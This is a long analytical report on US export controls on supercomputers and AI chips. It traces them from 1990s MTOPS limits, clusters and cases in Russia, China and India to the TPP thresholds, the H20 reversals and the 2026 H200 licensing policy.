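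The network still matters a great deal. China's LineShine, first on the TOP500 (2026) list in November, has about 45,000 processors. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) describes it as a cluster, but its builders used custom processors and a proprietary network rather than office equipment. On Linpack, the ranking test, it reaches 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second. On HPCG, which requires moving much more data from memory and between computers, it reaches 1 percent of that speed. Japan's older Fugaku reaches about 3.6 percent of its own Linpack speed.

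Later history therefore supports the State Department's view of where computing was going. It also supports the Defense Department's skeptics on the narrower point that ordinary computers linked together can't match a top supercomputer without a very good network. That would have been a reason to control the network, and officials considered doing so.

### The search for another control

GAO listed 12 possible replacements or additions in an appendix to its December 2000 report, without judging whether they were feasible. Most of them would not have restricted clusters. If the government had limited the number of processors in each computer, for example, a buyer could have linked a hundred small computers instead of ordering one large one. Rating each machine by the highest speed its owner could reach with upgrades would have had the same weakness, since the owner could still have linked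 several machines after delivery.

The government could have targeted clusters directly by restricting the switches and interface cards that connect computers. But officials and manufacturers told GAO that companies around the world made this equipment, that it was fairly cheap, and that restrictions would work only if every producing country enforced them. Industry representatives thought some of the fastest equipment might be controllable because it was proprietary and customers depended on the manufacturer's support.

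McLoughlin and Fergusson describe another proposal, to assess a country's networks, software and communication capacity before allowing computer exports to it. The reasoning was that a country without good networks could not make much use of clusters. But a country could improve its networks after buying the computers, and might buy the computers to help do so.

Software controls had the most influential supporters. John Hamre had helped negotiate the 1999 increase as deputy defense secretary, and he later headed CSIS when it recommended dropping the hardware controls. He wanted the government to control the military code instead. "You can't develop a next-generation military fighter with commercial code," he said, according to Washington Technology's *Study* (2002). Defense officials were considering programs that would run on only one type of machine or destroy themselves if someone tampered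 with them.

Most of the officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed saw little to gain from new software rules. In their view, secrecy classifications, export controls and companies' own protections already covered the programs that could be controlled. The rest were too easy to copy for controls to work, and free operating systems such as Linux were available to anyone with an internet connection. The director of the Defense Department's computing modernization program partly disagreed, pointing out that several commercial programs stopped working unless the vendor supplied a new key each year.

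GAO's experts also discussed attaching devices to exported computers so that American officials could monitor them remotely. The buyer would have to cooperate and might tamper with the device, and even a working device could not show what the computer was calculating. Livermore's analysts discussed a simpler change, raising the threshold to the 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS that clusters could already reach. This would have made the rule consistent, but critics questioned how officials would choose the level, and officials would have had to keep raising it as chips and networks improved.

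The computing modernization program was studying one limit that did account for the differences between tasks. It was based on how fast data could move between a computer's processors and its main memory, and would have singled out traditional supercomputers, such as those made by Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, which could solve military problems that clusters could not. Industry experts put the total market at about 300 machines a year, few enough to track. The department was still reviewing the idea when GAO reported, and gave the auditors no further details. The extra weight for vector processors in the 2006 formula was a cruder version of the same idea.

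The last option on GAO's list, which was not an export control, was for the Defense Department to accept that other countries would get the computing power and prepare for what they might do with it. GAO recommended that the department work out which countermeasures it needed, and Defense replied that it already assessed potential adversaries' capabilities continually. But GAO found that none of the studies under way covered the threat from clusters of unlicensed computers.

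## Did the controls hold anyone back while they lasted?

Governments had restricted computer sales for half a century by the end of the 1990s, when a buyer could get around the speed limits by linking ordinary machines. For most of that time, nobody sold ordinary machines fast enough to be worth linking. To show that the controls held a country back, an analyst would need evidence that its scientists wanted faster computers, could not get them because of the controls, and did worse work as a result. American officials often knew roughly which computers a rival had, but they rarely knew what its weapons designers did with them or would have done with better ones.

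### The Soviet Union

Goodman and colleagues called the Cold War controls on fast computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because they knew of few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a Western one. Lind and Mastanduno rate CoCom much less favorably in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, arguing that the Soviet Union got hold of much of the technology it needed but fell behind because its economy could not absorb it.

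The Soviet government tried hard to acquire Western equipment. In 1963 the KGB set up a branch for this purpose, Directorate T, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers around the world were working on it. About sixty worked from the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley, looking for chips and chip designs. In 1982 John McMahon, the deputy director of the CIA, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

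Private smugglers helped the Soviet Union get around the controls. In the late 1970s Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used a string of companies in California and West Germany to buy American chipmaking equipment and send it to the Soviet Union. In late 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of a Digital Equipment VAX 11/782 computer that had left the United States for South Africa and was on its way to the Soviet Union.

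These cases support Lind and Mastanduno's claim that CoCom leaked, but they do not contradict Goodman and colleagues, who were writing only about the fastest computers. Bruchhausen dealt mainly in the tools for making chips. The VAX was a minicomputer, a type of machine that many companies and universities owned, and was much slower than a Cray. Supercomputers were harder to steal. Johnston points out that the early ones were large, that manufacturers built very few, and that buyers needed the maker's help for years. Still, investigators may never hear about a successful theft, so a short list of known cases is only limited evidence that such thefts were rare.

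The computers Soviet engineers built give some idea of what they lacked. The Elbrus-2, a ten-processor machine of the mid-1980s, had a peak speed of 94 Mflops, while the Cray-1 had reached 160 Mflops about a decade earlier. The gap remained after the Soviet Union broke up. According to Johnston, the 1994 paper by Goodman and American and Russian colleagues found that Russian manufacturers could not yet make the equivalent of Intel's 386, which had gone on sale in 1985 and was in desktop computers all over the United States by the early 1990s.

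It is much harder to say how much of this gap the controls caused. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, mainly blame the Soviet system. They report that even the studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a significant effect. In their account, getting the hardware was the easy part. A modern computing center in 1985 also needed hardware and software engineers, data analysts, technical managers and people to keep it supplied. Soviet agents and traders usually brought home a finished product without the knowledge needed to maintain it or design the next one.

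Lind and Mastanduno give similar reasons. Planners judged Soviet factory managers by whether they met their quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put the quota at risk. Copying was also slow. By the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western chip plant, Western companies had moved on to a better one. In the chemical industry, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve three times counterclockwise.

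Other experts gave the controls more credit. Philip Hanson, who wrote a standard study of Soviet technology imports, thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later studied documents from a source code-named Farewell inside Directorate T and calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

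Mountain's estimate and the later one differ on how big the lead was in the 1970s, and neither separates the effect of the controls from everything else that kept the Soviet Union behind. The Farewell calculation counts against the argument that Soviet industry could not use what it stole. If smuggled and stolen technology closed about half the gap in ten years, Soviet engineers must have made good use of some of it. So a control that did keep technology out, as the supercomputer controls apparently did, could have held them back.

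It is unclear how much the embargo weakened the Soviet armed forces. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades. Its weapons designers could also test real nuclear devices, so they depended less on simulation than designers in a country that had run few tests. There is also little reason to think the embargo led the Soviet Union to start building computers. Its engineers had made their own machines since the early 1950s, and a military superpower would hardly have relied on American suppliers for its most sensitive work even if the United States had allowed it.

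### Russia's weapons laboratories

The Russian cases of the 1990s come closer to a direct test, because Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories asked for particular computers, were refused by the US government, and got others anyway. After Russia signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, its officials said they needed fast computers to keep their existing weapons safe and reliable. American critics feared that the laboratories would use them to design new weapons. The Clinton administration turned down Hewlett-Packard's application to sell a Convex SPP-2000 to the Ministry of Atomic Energy, and a similar application from IBM.

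In February 1997 the Russian minister Viktor Mikhailov announced that his ministry had bought several Silicon Graphics computers without an export license. Press reports put their speed at about 4,500 MTOPS, above the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers in Russia. According to Johnston, Mikhailov said openly that the computers were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and were "10 times faster than any previously available in Russia".

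If the minister was right, the best computer in Russia until then was rated at about 450 MTOPS, less than half as fast as the Cray on which American engineers designed the F-22. He was boasting and may have exaggerated, but an Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and other observers thought its computer makers were 3 to 10 years behind the West. Russian weapons scientists had evidently been working with slow machines. The controls were one reason, and lack of money was another. GAO found that Russian computer makers had suffered from the country's economic troubles and had few customers.

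Edward McCracken, the head of Silicon Graphics, said the Russians had told his company that the computers were for environmental science, and admitted "serious judgmental errors". The buyer had used the name All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics. A directory that the Commerce Department had published in 1995 to help exporters listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility, and the institute's website mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. The 1996 rules made the seller responsible for finding this out. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for stricter controls, called this a "dishonor system" and told Congress that without Mikhailov's boast the government would probably not have known about the sale.

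Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb, obtained 16 IBM computers in violation of the license rules. The United States at first demanded them back. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that after two years of negotiations, Russia agreed instead to move them out of the laboratory to a new commercial computing center, which opened in October 1999 in Sarov, the laboratory's town. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking the export laws by selling computers to Arzamas-16, and was fined the maximum, $8.5 million. The penalty may have made other companies more careful, but the computers stayed near the weapons designers.

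Russia's gain from fast computers was probably modest. In its 1998 assessment, the Energy Department judged that they would do less for Russia's nuclear program than for China's, because Russia had so much experience with real tests. But it thought the computers could still give the Russians more confidence that their old weapons would work.

### Changsha and the Cox Committee

An American computer also reached a military buyer in China, but this one was later returned. In December 1996 Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller of Sun Microsystems computers, sold a high-performance machine to what it described as a scientific institute in China. The computer changed owners again before delivery and arrived at an institute in Changsha in March 1997. Automated Systems told Sun it understood the new owner to be a college that would use the machine for teaching and research.

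An export enforcement official at the Commerce Department learned of the sale, asked the American embassy in Beijing about the institute, and passed the answer on to Sun. Sun then tried to get its computer back. China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had any connection with the armed forces. Later it said that no such institute existed and that the real buyer was Yuanwang, a company belonging to the government commission in charge of defense technology. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the institute as a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army. The ministry declined to help officially, but the computer was back in the United States on November 6, 1997, about eight months after it had reached Changsha.

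The House committee under Christopher Cox reviewed this case and many others for its May 1999 report. It found that Chinese buyers had evaded the American controls, that US officials had not monitored or enforced them properly, and that American companies generally did not know what their Chinese customers did with the machines. The committee could not clearly distinguish private from state-owned companies in China, so the distinction between civilian and military buyers on which the American rules depended meant little there.

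The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. The figure is somewhat uncertain because it combines 146 machines that companies shipped without a license in 1996 and 1997, 434 that they gave notice of in the first nine months of 1998, and 23 for which the government had approved licenses since 1994. About three-quarters of the exported machines were below 4,000 MTOPS, under the level that Goodman and colleagues had called uncontrollable in 1995.

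The committee judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, though it acknowledged that information about Chinese military uses was limited. It thought machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS were useful for two-dimensional simulations of warheads but could not say how useful. To judge a new warhead without testing it, a country would need a full three-dimensional simulation, which required a million MTOPS or more.

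The fastest American computers that China had legally bought were rated at about 10,000 MTOPS, a hundredth of that level. Even the 70,000 MTOPS clusters of 1999 fell far short. China had stopped nuclear testing in 1996, so its designers had more reason than the Russians to want a machine at that level, and no American company could sell them one without a license. If the controls held back any nuclear program in the late 1990s, it was probably China's. But the committee's evidence covered which computers China had acquired, and it had nothing comparable on work its scientists had failed to do for lack of better ones.

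It is also disputed whether Chinese buyers upgraded American computers past the limit. Johnston describes reports from June 1997 that China had hundreds of American machines above the 2,000 MTOPS limit because buyers had ordered models of about 1,900 MTOPS and added boards. A year later GAO found no evidence of such upgrades. Chinese officials said that the large computers they had bought were for weather forecasting, earthquake protection and other scientific work.

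### Checking on computers after delivery

In principle, American officials could have settled such questions through the visits that the 1997 act required. In its 1999 report *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, GAO counted 390 computers exported in fiscal year 1998 that officials had to check. The Commerce Department had completed checks on 104 of them, or about 27 percent, and had found nothing wrong. An unfinished check had turned up two computers that might have been diverted to a military user.

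Nearly two-thirds of the 286 unchecked computers had gone to China, so the clean results came mostly from the countries where checking was easiest. China allowed no visits until June 1998, saying they violated its sovereignty. It then signed an agreement to allow checks, but it treated American requests as non-binding, had its own ministry carry out the inspections, and refused any inspection more than six months after a computer had arrived. The agreement did not cover computers delivered before it, or those that companies had sold to civilian buyers without a license. By mid-November 1998, officials had completed one check in China.

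The Cox Committee wanted Congress to insist on open inspections and to lower the computer speed limits for China if China refused. The Clinton administration agreed that American officials should be able to see how buyers used licensed computers, but said no country would accept unannounced visits. It also thought it wasteful to inspect every site regardless of the owner's business or how often officials had already visited.

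By January 2002 the backlog in China had grown to about 700 checks. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the Commerce official who gave that figure also testified that the Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with potential military uses. GAO testified that year that Commerce had had "continuous difficulties" monitoring sensitive exports.

A completed visit did not prove much either. The inspectors had no special training in computers and could usually confirm only that the machine was where it should be. To find out what it had been calculating, they would have had to examine its internal records, which was expensive, and few owners would have welcomed it. Officials at the American weapons laboratories said that an owner could easily hide a computer's real use. Inspectors could therefore catch a buyer who had moved a machine, as in the Changsha case, but not one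 who secretly ran weapons programs on a weather-forecasting computer.

### India and the Param

Supporters and opponents of the controls both used India as an example. In the 1980s the Indian government wanted to buy a Cray X-MP/24, but the United States would sell it only a smaller Cray, for weather forecasting and under safeguards. In 1988 India founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing to build its own supercomputer. The center finished its first Param supercomputer in 1991. The Param 8600 followed a year later, with a speed on paper of 1,500 Mflops, more than nine times that of a Cray-1.

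In 1990 Cray applied to sell India another supercomputer, but the deal collapsed in 1993 with the application still under review. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the case "a horror story". According to Johnston, industry representatives said the delay had driven India to develop its own machine, which it then marketed in competition with Cray.

The dates do not fit that version well. India had set up its computing center two years before Cray filed the application, and the Param 8600 was running a year before the deal fell through. The refusal of the 1980s is a more likely cause, and India is the clearest case here of denial setting off a domestic program. The refusal was probably not the only cause, because Indian governments had long wanted to depend less on foreign technology.

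Advocates of strict controls called the story a "straw man". They argued that the delay had postponed India's secret work on nuclear weapons, and that Cray had not lost a market to foreign rivals because nobody else was offering India an equivalent computer. Johnston takes these arguments from an interview with an unnamed US official and cites no evidence that the weapons program slowed. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and tested several more in May 1998.

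GAO reported that by then India could probably make computers in the range that the Energy Department thought useful to Indian weapons designers, although India had not let American officials test the Param machines. India could not have made such computers in the 1980s, so if the refusals delayed India, they did so during that decade.

### China from Galaxy to TaihuLight

China's National University of Defense Technology completed the first Galaxy supercomputer, which performed about 100 million operations per second, in 1983. The special controls on supercomputers began a year later, when the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales, so they cannot have started China's program, though CoCom's general embargo may have. Progress was slow for the next 15 years. In 1992 Galaxy-II was only about a quarter as fast as India's Param. In 1998 GAO found that China, India and Russia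 still made fast computers only in small numbers, and that these were less powerful and of lower quality than American, Japanese and European ones.

By 2013 the same Chinese university had built Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world, with tens of thousands of Intel processors. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centers on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The department said it believed China was using Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine for work on nuclear explosives. In April Intel confirmed that the government had refused it a license to supply the chips for an upgrade.

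In June 2016 China took first place on the Top500 list with another computer, Sunway TaihuLight. It ran the Linpack test at 93 petaflops (93 million billion operations per second), nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2, on processors that Chinese engineers had designed. The work was well under way before the American refusal 14 months earlier, though many people concluded that the refusal had backfired. Fourteen months is not long enough to design a new processor, manufacture about 40,000 of them and build a supercomputer around them, and an earlier processor from the same line was already running a large Chinese machine, Sunway BlueLight, in 2011. The refusal may still have brought the project more money or attention.

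The effect on Tianhe-2 itself is easier to see. The refusal seems to have delayed its upgrade by two or three years. The university had planned the upgrade for 2015, but the upgraded computer, which used the university's own Matrix-2000 accelerator chips instead of Intel's, first appeared on the Top500 in June 2018, at 61 petaflops. The university had presented the design of its chip in July 2015, three months after Intel's announcement, so here too the engineers had probably started earlier, but the refusal meant they had to rely on their own chip.

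The ban did not fully cut off the supply of American chips. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the university got around it and obtained Intel's Xeon processors for advanced supercomputers. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, judged that the ban had done nothing to keep chips from reaching China's armed forces indirectly, through shell companies. China's main nuclear weapons laboratory, the Academy of Engineering Physics, also had modern Intel and Nvidia chips of kinds that anyone could order on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Small purchases like these are harder to stop than the sale of a complete supercomputer, and they are enough for many research projects.

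### What did the controls cost American companies?

If the controls achieved delays of a few years at best, their value depended partly on how much they cost the United States. The computer industry said its losses were large. In 1994 the Council on Competitiveness, a group that favored freer trade, put the losses from the remaining controls on fast computers at about $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. Even if all those sales were lost in a single year, they would equal about 2 percent of the industry's $30 billion in overseas sales in 1992. A Sun Microsystems executive complained to Congress that the company's products had an average life of only 18 months, so a review of several months used up a good part of the time Sun had to sell a model.

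In 1998, GAO asked American manufacturers and their foreign subsidiaries about sales in tier 3 countries. The companies mostly competed with one another, and none could name a sale it had lost to a foreign competitor. No subsidiary said it had lost such a sale because it had to wait for an American license.

US companies had few foreign competitors to lose sales to. Three Japanese manufacturers competed worldwide, and two told GAO that they had sold nothing to tier 3 countries. The third, Fujitsu, gave sales figures only by region, so GAO could not tell whether it had sold to those countries. One German company had made a handful of sales to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold a computer outside the European Union. This was one reason GAO doubted that China or Russia could easily buy a comparable machine elsewhere.

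The Commerce Department disagreed, saying that several foreign manufacturers made competing machines. When GAO asked for proof, the department cited studies from 1995 that had not examined whether buyers in the controlled countries could get the machines freely. GAO's staff had also visited Singapore and found that nobody there could yet make a high-performance computer.

The industry's estimate and GAO's finding are less contradictory than they seem. The industry's $640 million figure dates from before the 1996 reform, when the limits were much lower, while GAO examined the market after it. The industry also estimated all the sales that the controls had prevented, whereas GAO asked only about those lost to foreign competitors. A Chinese laboratory that could not get an American computer might have gone without one, and that lost sale would count only in the industry's estimate.

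An American company loses money whenever an export is refused, but the refusal serves its purpose of leaving the buyer worse off only if nobody else can supply the machine. If a foreign company makes the sale instead, the buyer gets its computer and the control has achieved nothing. GAO's evidence suggests that in the late 1990s most refusals above 2,000 MTOPS left the buyer without another supplier, at least if the buyer wanted a complete machine from its manufacturer.

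The refused sales involved little money. Between January 1992 and September 1997, the Commerce Department rejected 100 license applications for high-performance computers to China, worth $11.8 million in total, or about $118,000 each. These figures leave out customers who went elsewhere during a long review and sales for which companies never applied. Nobody had a reliable count of those.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, commenting on GAO's report, said that the United States was itself helping to create foreign availability by selling computers and computer parts abroad. India's Param machines ran on American microprocessors, and China built its Galaxy and Dawning computers of the 1990s with American technology. To stop those projects, the US government would have had to control chips as well as finished computers, when Intel and its competitors were selling chips by the million.

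## What do today's AI chip controls limit, and how have their thresholds moved?

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful chips as well as complete computers, mainly to slow China's military use of artificial intelligence (AI). The main threshold for a single chip, a score of 4,800, has not changed since then, although Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024, scores about 36,000. Officials have instead changed what they measure besides speed, which buyers need a license, and how readily they grant one.

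### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the same simple arithmetic many times at once. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors (GPUs), which draw images on a screen. The largest seller is the American company Nvidia. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers arranged in tables. To produce a word, a computer multiplies its input by these tables and adds up the results. An accelerator has hundreds of units that each multiply a small block of a table in one step. Models tolerate rounding that would spoil a weapons simulation, so the chips mostly work with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. The older measure for computers, APP, leaves out calculations with such short numbers, so it would miss most of an AI chip's work.

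Training a model means repeatedly adjusting all its numbers to improve its output. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but it typically achieves about 40 percent of that in a large training run. At that rate, a single H100 would have needed about 3,000 years. Meta used up to 16,000 of them, which would take about ten weeks at the same efficiency.

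The model is also too big for one chip's memory, so each chip holds part of it and constantly exchanges results with the others. As with a weather forecast on a cluster, slow connections leave the chips idle. Running a finished model, by contrast, often depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on the speed of its arithmetic, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory for each new word.

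### October 2022: speed and connections

The October 2022 rule set two main conditions. A chip needed a license for China if it met both:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processed, came to 4,800 or more;
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.

Multiplying by the length of the numbers makes different kinds of arithmetic comparable, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones. For the H100, the score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its connections run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials had evidently set both thresholds to cover the A100.

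Nvidia needed only to get below one of these thresholds. In November 2022 it introduced the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and the following spring it introduced the H800, an H100 with the same change. Both kept their full arithmetic speed for AI, and Chinese companies could buy them without a license. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

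The 2022 rules also addressed two problems that had defeated the computer controls. They covered chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips. They also restricted sales for any Chinese supercomputer with a peak of 100 petaflops or more on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. This definition includes clusters as well as single machines, if all the parts fit within that space.

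### October 2023: total performance and density

A year later, the Commerce Department closed the gap that Nvidia had used. It dropped the test of connection speed and kept the score, now named total processing performance (TPP). The formal definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can complete per second. Each step counts as two operations, as it does in manufacturers' data sheets. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, the exporter uses the length that gives the highest score. Some chips double their advertised speed by skipping zeros, but the exporter ignores that gain.

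The rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a manufacturer could have divided a large chip into smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and let the buyer link them together, much as buyers had once linked ordinary computers. An H100 measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.4. Dividing it into four equal chips would lower the TPP of each to about 3,950 but leave the density unchanged.

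For data-center chips, the limits became:

- **Full license requirement:** a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- **Prior notice:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The seller could ship to China if the government did not object within 25 days, a procedure much like the ten-day notices of 1998.

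A manufacturer could still avoid the rule by dividing the H100 into ten smaller chips, each with a TPP of about 1,580. But the buyer would then need ten times as many chips, and many more connections between them, to get the same computing power. The rule therefore made linking chips more expensive, though still possible.

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit below all these limits. It used the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but delivered only about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP was therefore 2,368, just below 2,400, and its density was 2.9, below 3.2. The scores in the table follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

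| Chip | TPP | Connections (GB per second) | Density | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Escaped in 2022, covered from 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | Escaped in 2022, covered from 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Below the 2023 limits |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 | 8.7 | Escaped in 2022, covered from 2023 |
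| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 64 | 7.7 | Below the limit for gaming cards |

The 2022 controls didn't cover the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, because it has no fast connection to other chips. But it performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. Once the government dropped the connection test, the card was covered because its TPP exceeded 4,800. The density limits don't apply to chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, so Nvidia only had to bring the TPP below that threshold. At the end of 2023 it introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 percent fewer computing units.

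Gaming cards are the closest parallel under these rules to the 1990s, when ordinary products kept passing the threshold. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 of 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700. Officials let sellers of such cards use the notice procedure and did not raise the threshold, as they probably would have in the 1990s. Nvidia again made a slower version for China, the RTX 5090D, with a TPP of about 4,750.

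The Commerce Department changed its chip rule in 2023 mainly because Nvidia had designed chips to avoid the first version's limits, but it also wanted a simpler rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security had received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rules for chips and chipmaking equipment, including a complaint that only a small group of experts could understand the rules. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations. It also extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Officials would normally refuse applications for China and approve those for most of the newly added countries.

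In December 2024 the US government added high-bandwidth memory to its chip controls. This is the fast memory that manufacturers stack next to the processor in an AI accelerator, and Chinese chip designers had been buying it from abroad for their own products.

### The country caps that never took effect

By then, officials were worried about chips reaching Chinese companies through other countries. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export advanced chips to any country. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies generally had to comply from May 15, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The rule also restricted exports of closed model weights, the unpublished numbers that make up a trained model.

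Eighteen close allies could buy chips largely without limits. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred from buying them. Most other countries would each have had a total allowance of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although approved data-center companies could build beyond it. A small buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without reducing its country's allowance.

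This threshold was different because it limited a country's total computing power, not the speed of each chip. Buyers could not get around it by linking smaller chips, since every advanced chip counted toward the same total. But it angered governments that had not been subject to the controls before. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American allies had protested, and that companies were then unsure for some time which parts still applied. The government formally removed the rule only in November 2026.

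### The H20 reversals

TPP leaves out memory, a weakness it shares with the older computer measures. The H20 had about 15 percent of the H100's TPP, but it could read its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with the H100's 3,350. It was good for running large models, though poor for training them.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any chip with similar memory or connection speeds. Officials did not change the TPP limit. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips ending up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

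The policy lasted three months. In July the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to an agreement on Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. Officials also argued that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

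The April decision can be defended as correcting the measure, since the H20 was more useful than its TPP indicated. The July decision was trade bargaining. Between April and July, the chip had not become harder to track or more useful for gaming or office work.

### The opening to the H200

President Trump next agreed to allow sales of a much more powerful chip, the H200. It is an H100 with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP as the H100, which is over three times the license threshold and almost seven times the H20's TPP. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025 and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

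The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026. Nvidia still needed a license to sell the H200 to China, but officials would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they should refuse it. The new policy applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so this time officials fitted the limit to chips that already existed. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

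An applicant must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and production for China will not take factory capacity from them;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use;
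- an independent laboratory in the United States will test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.

The chips had to pass through the United States for testing. This also let the government collect a 25 percent tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Of the changes since 2022, the 2026 rule on H200 sales to China looks most like the increases of the 1990s. An American manufacturer had lobbied for it, and the chip was no longer the company's best. But in the 1990s officials raised the limits because they expected comparable machines to be on sale everywhere. In 2026 they assumed that H200s were so scarce that sales to China could leave American customers short. The government also kept the license requirement and could refuse any sale, whereas each increase in the MTOPS threshold had ended licensing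 for most buyers of machines below the new level.

For months the new policy had little effect. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was largely because the Chinese government was refusing most deliveries. Technopolis News cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who thinks Beijing would rather build up demand for Chinese chips. Kessler seems to have wanted faster approvals, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said he had pressed his staff to speed them up.

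In August China began admitting limited numbers of H200s under its own import licenses. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In the quarter ending October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation.

On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Reuters reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January policy is still in force, so Nvidia or another company with a qualifying chip could still apply.

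### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting computing time abroad, in Malaysia for example, and sending its programs and data over the internet. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer quoted there, thinks some of this training may have taken place in data centers outside China.

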